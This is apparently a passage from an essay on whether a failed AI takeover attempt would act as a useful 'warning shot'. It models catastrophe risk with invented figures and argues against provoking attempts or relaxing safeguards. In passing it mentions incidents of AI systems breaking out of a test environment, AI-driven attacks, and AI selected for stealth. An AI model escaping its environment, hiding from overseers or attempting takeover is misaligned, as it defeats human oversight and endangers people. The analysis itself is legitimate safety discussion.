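| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Uncertain |
| Response available | Someone has a workable policy ready | Partly |

A failed attempt would be easier to attribute to AI than an AI-assisted pandemic, because investigators might never learn that AI had helped design the pathogen. But a developer could still call the attempt a malfunction, and a government could blame a foreign state. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, another forum essay, asks whether societies can still recognise a warning when their sources of information have become so poor.

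Backlash is the hardest condition to predict. Frightened people may want stronger AI to protect them, and an alarming incident can advertise the AI that caused it. Lawfare uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's grandest claims about its product. Nearly taking over a country would show that a company's AI was extremely powerful, which might attract militaries and investors even as it repelled voters.

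The eight conditions also leave out who reports the event. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* asks why the Hugging Face attack in July got so much attention when earlier incidents did not. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, but few people outside cybersecurity noticed. Anthropic had also disclosed, deep in a 244-page document, that a model broke out of a test environment. The essay suggests that the Hugging Face attack got attention partly because it made a good story and partly because the AI companies themselves said it mattered. If that is right, a developer that catches an AI before it acts will strongly influence whether anyone treats the event as a warning.

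### A model of the net risk

A simple model combines the two sides of the argument. Suppose the risk of a later catastrophe is 20% if no failed attempt happens. After an attempt, it falls to 8% if the response is strong and rises to 25% if the response is weak. All three figures are invented, and they describe the same world with the same AIs, so the comparison leaves out the bad news that an attempt would bring. If p is the chance of a strong response, the risk after an attempt is

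0.08p + 0.25(1 − p)

If the chance of a strong response is 40%, the risk of a later catastrophe is 18.2%, slightly lower than it would be without the attempt. If the chance is 25%, the risk is 20.75%, which is slightly higher. The attempt leaves the risk unchanged when the chance of a strong response is (25 − 20) / (25 − 8), or about 29%.

The next table changes one figure at a time by four percentage points.

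| Change | Risk if p is 40% | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 29% |
| Risk after a strong response is 4% | 16.6% | 24% |
| Risk after a strong response is 12% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Risk after a weak response is 21% | 15.8% | 8% |
| Risk after a weak response is 29% | 20.6% | 43% |
| Risk without an attempt is 16% | 18.2% | 53% |
| Risk without an attempt is 24% | 18.2% | 6% |

The break-even chance of a strong response depends most on the risk without an attempt and the risk after a weak response. If the world is already on a fairly safe course, a failed attempt can lower the risk less and raise it more. If a weak response does almost no harm, even a small chance of a strong one makes the attempt helpful on balance. Selection for stealth therefore matters a great deal, because it would make a weak response worse than none.

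The chance of a strong response is the easiest figure for people to change. Raising it from 25% to 40% lowers the risk by about 2.6 percentage points, which is more than the benefit of the attempt in the better case. This supports the argument in *Preparing for a warning shot* that, when the response is uncertain, people should prepare one in advance.

Once an attempt has happened, seven of the eight conditions remain. If they were independent and all necessary, each would need about an 84% chance of being met for the overall chance to reach 29%, since 0.84⁷ is about 0.295. But the conditions overlap, because an attack that kills many people is likely to be both visceral and sudden, so the chance each one needs is somewhat lower.

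Heavier damage changes several figures at once. It probably makes people more willing to act, but it leaves them less able to. The three cases below are also invented.

| Damage | Chance of a strong response | Risk after a strong response | Risk after a weak response | Overall risk | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 20% | 8% | 23% | 20.0% | 20% |
| Serious | 40% | 8% | 25% | 18.2% | 29% |
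| Devastating | 60% | 14% | 32% | 21.2% | 67% |

In the last row, a strong response is three times as likely as after an almost harmless attempt, but the overall risk is higher because a ruined country can pass a strict law and have nobody to enforce it. These figures would support the idea that a medium-sized disaster does the most good, but only because of the assumption that serious damage doubles the chance of a strong response and barely weakens institutions. COVID-19 is a reason to doubt that more deaths reliably lead to better policy.

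### Whether anyone should welcome an attempt

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI, says the chief executive of a leading AI company told him privately that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would be the best case, because it would get governments to regulate (NDTV, *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*).

Nobody can estimate the chance of a strong response well enough to know whether a failed attempt would save lives overall. For example, an attempt might kill 10,000 people, and the later catastrophe might kill all 8 billion. If the chance of a strong response is 40%, the attempt lowers the risk of the catastrophe from 20% to 18.2%, which saves 144 million lives on average. If the chance is 25%, the attempt raises the risk to 20.75%, which causes 60 million more deaths on average, in addition to the 10,000 that are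 certain in both cases.

The executive's reasoning also leaves out the best option, which is for governments to adopt the strong response without waiting for an attack. In the model, that might bring the risk close to 8% with nobody killed. An AI company's chief executive is unusually well placed to help bring this about by supporting regulation in public as well as in private.

So nobody should welcome a failed takeover attempt, and it would be far worse to provoke one or to relax safeguards in the hope of a useful scare. The people killed in the attempt would not have agreed to die for a better chance of regulation. Attack Surface AI, a newsletter, holds that nobody should cause warning shots or hope for them, though good can come of them. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the danger is extreme, also advise against "praying for a minor catastrophe".

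If an AI is going to attempt a takeover either way, it is reasonable to prefer an early failure to a later success. People could be relieved that the attempt failed and determined to learn from it while wishing it had never happened. They can also learn from incidents that do much less harm, such as the Hugging Face attack.
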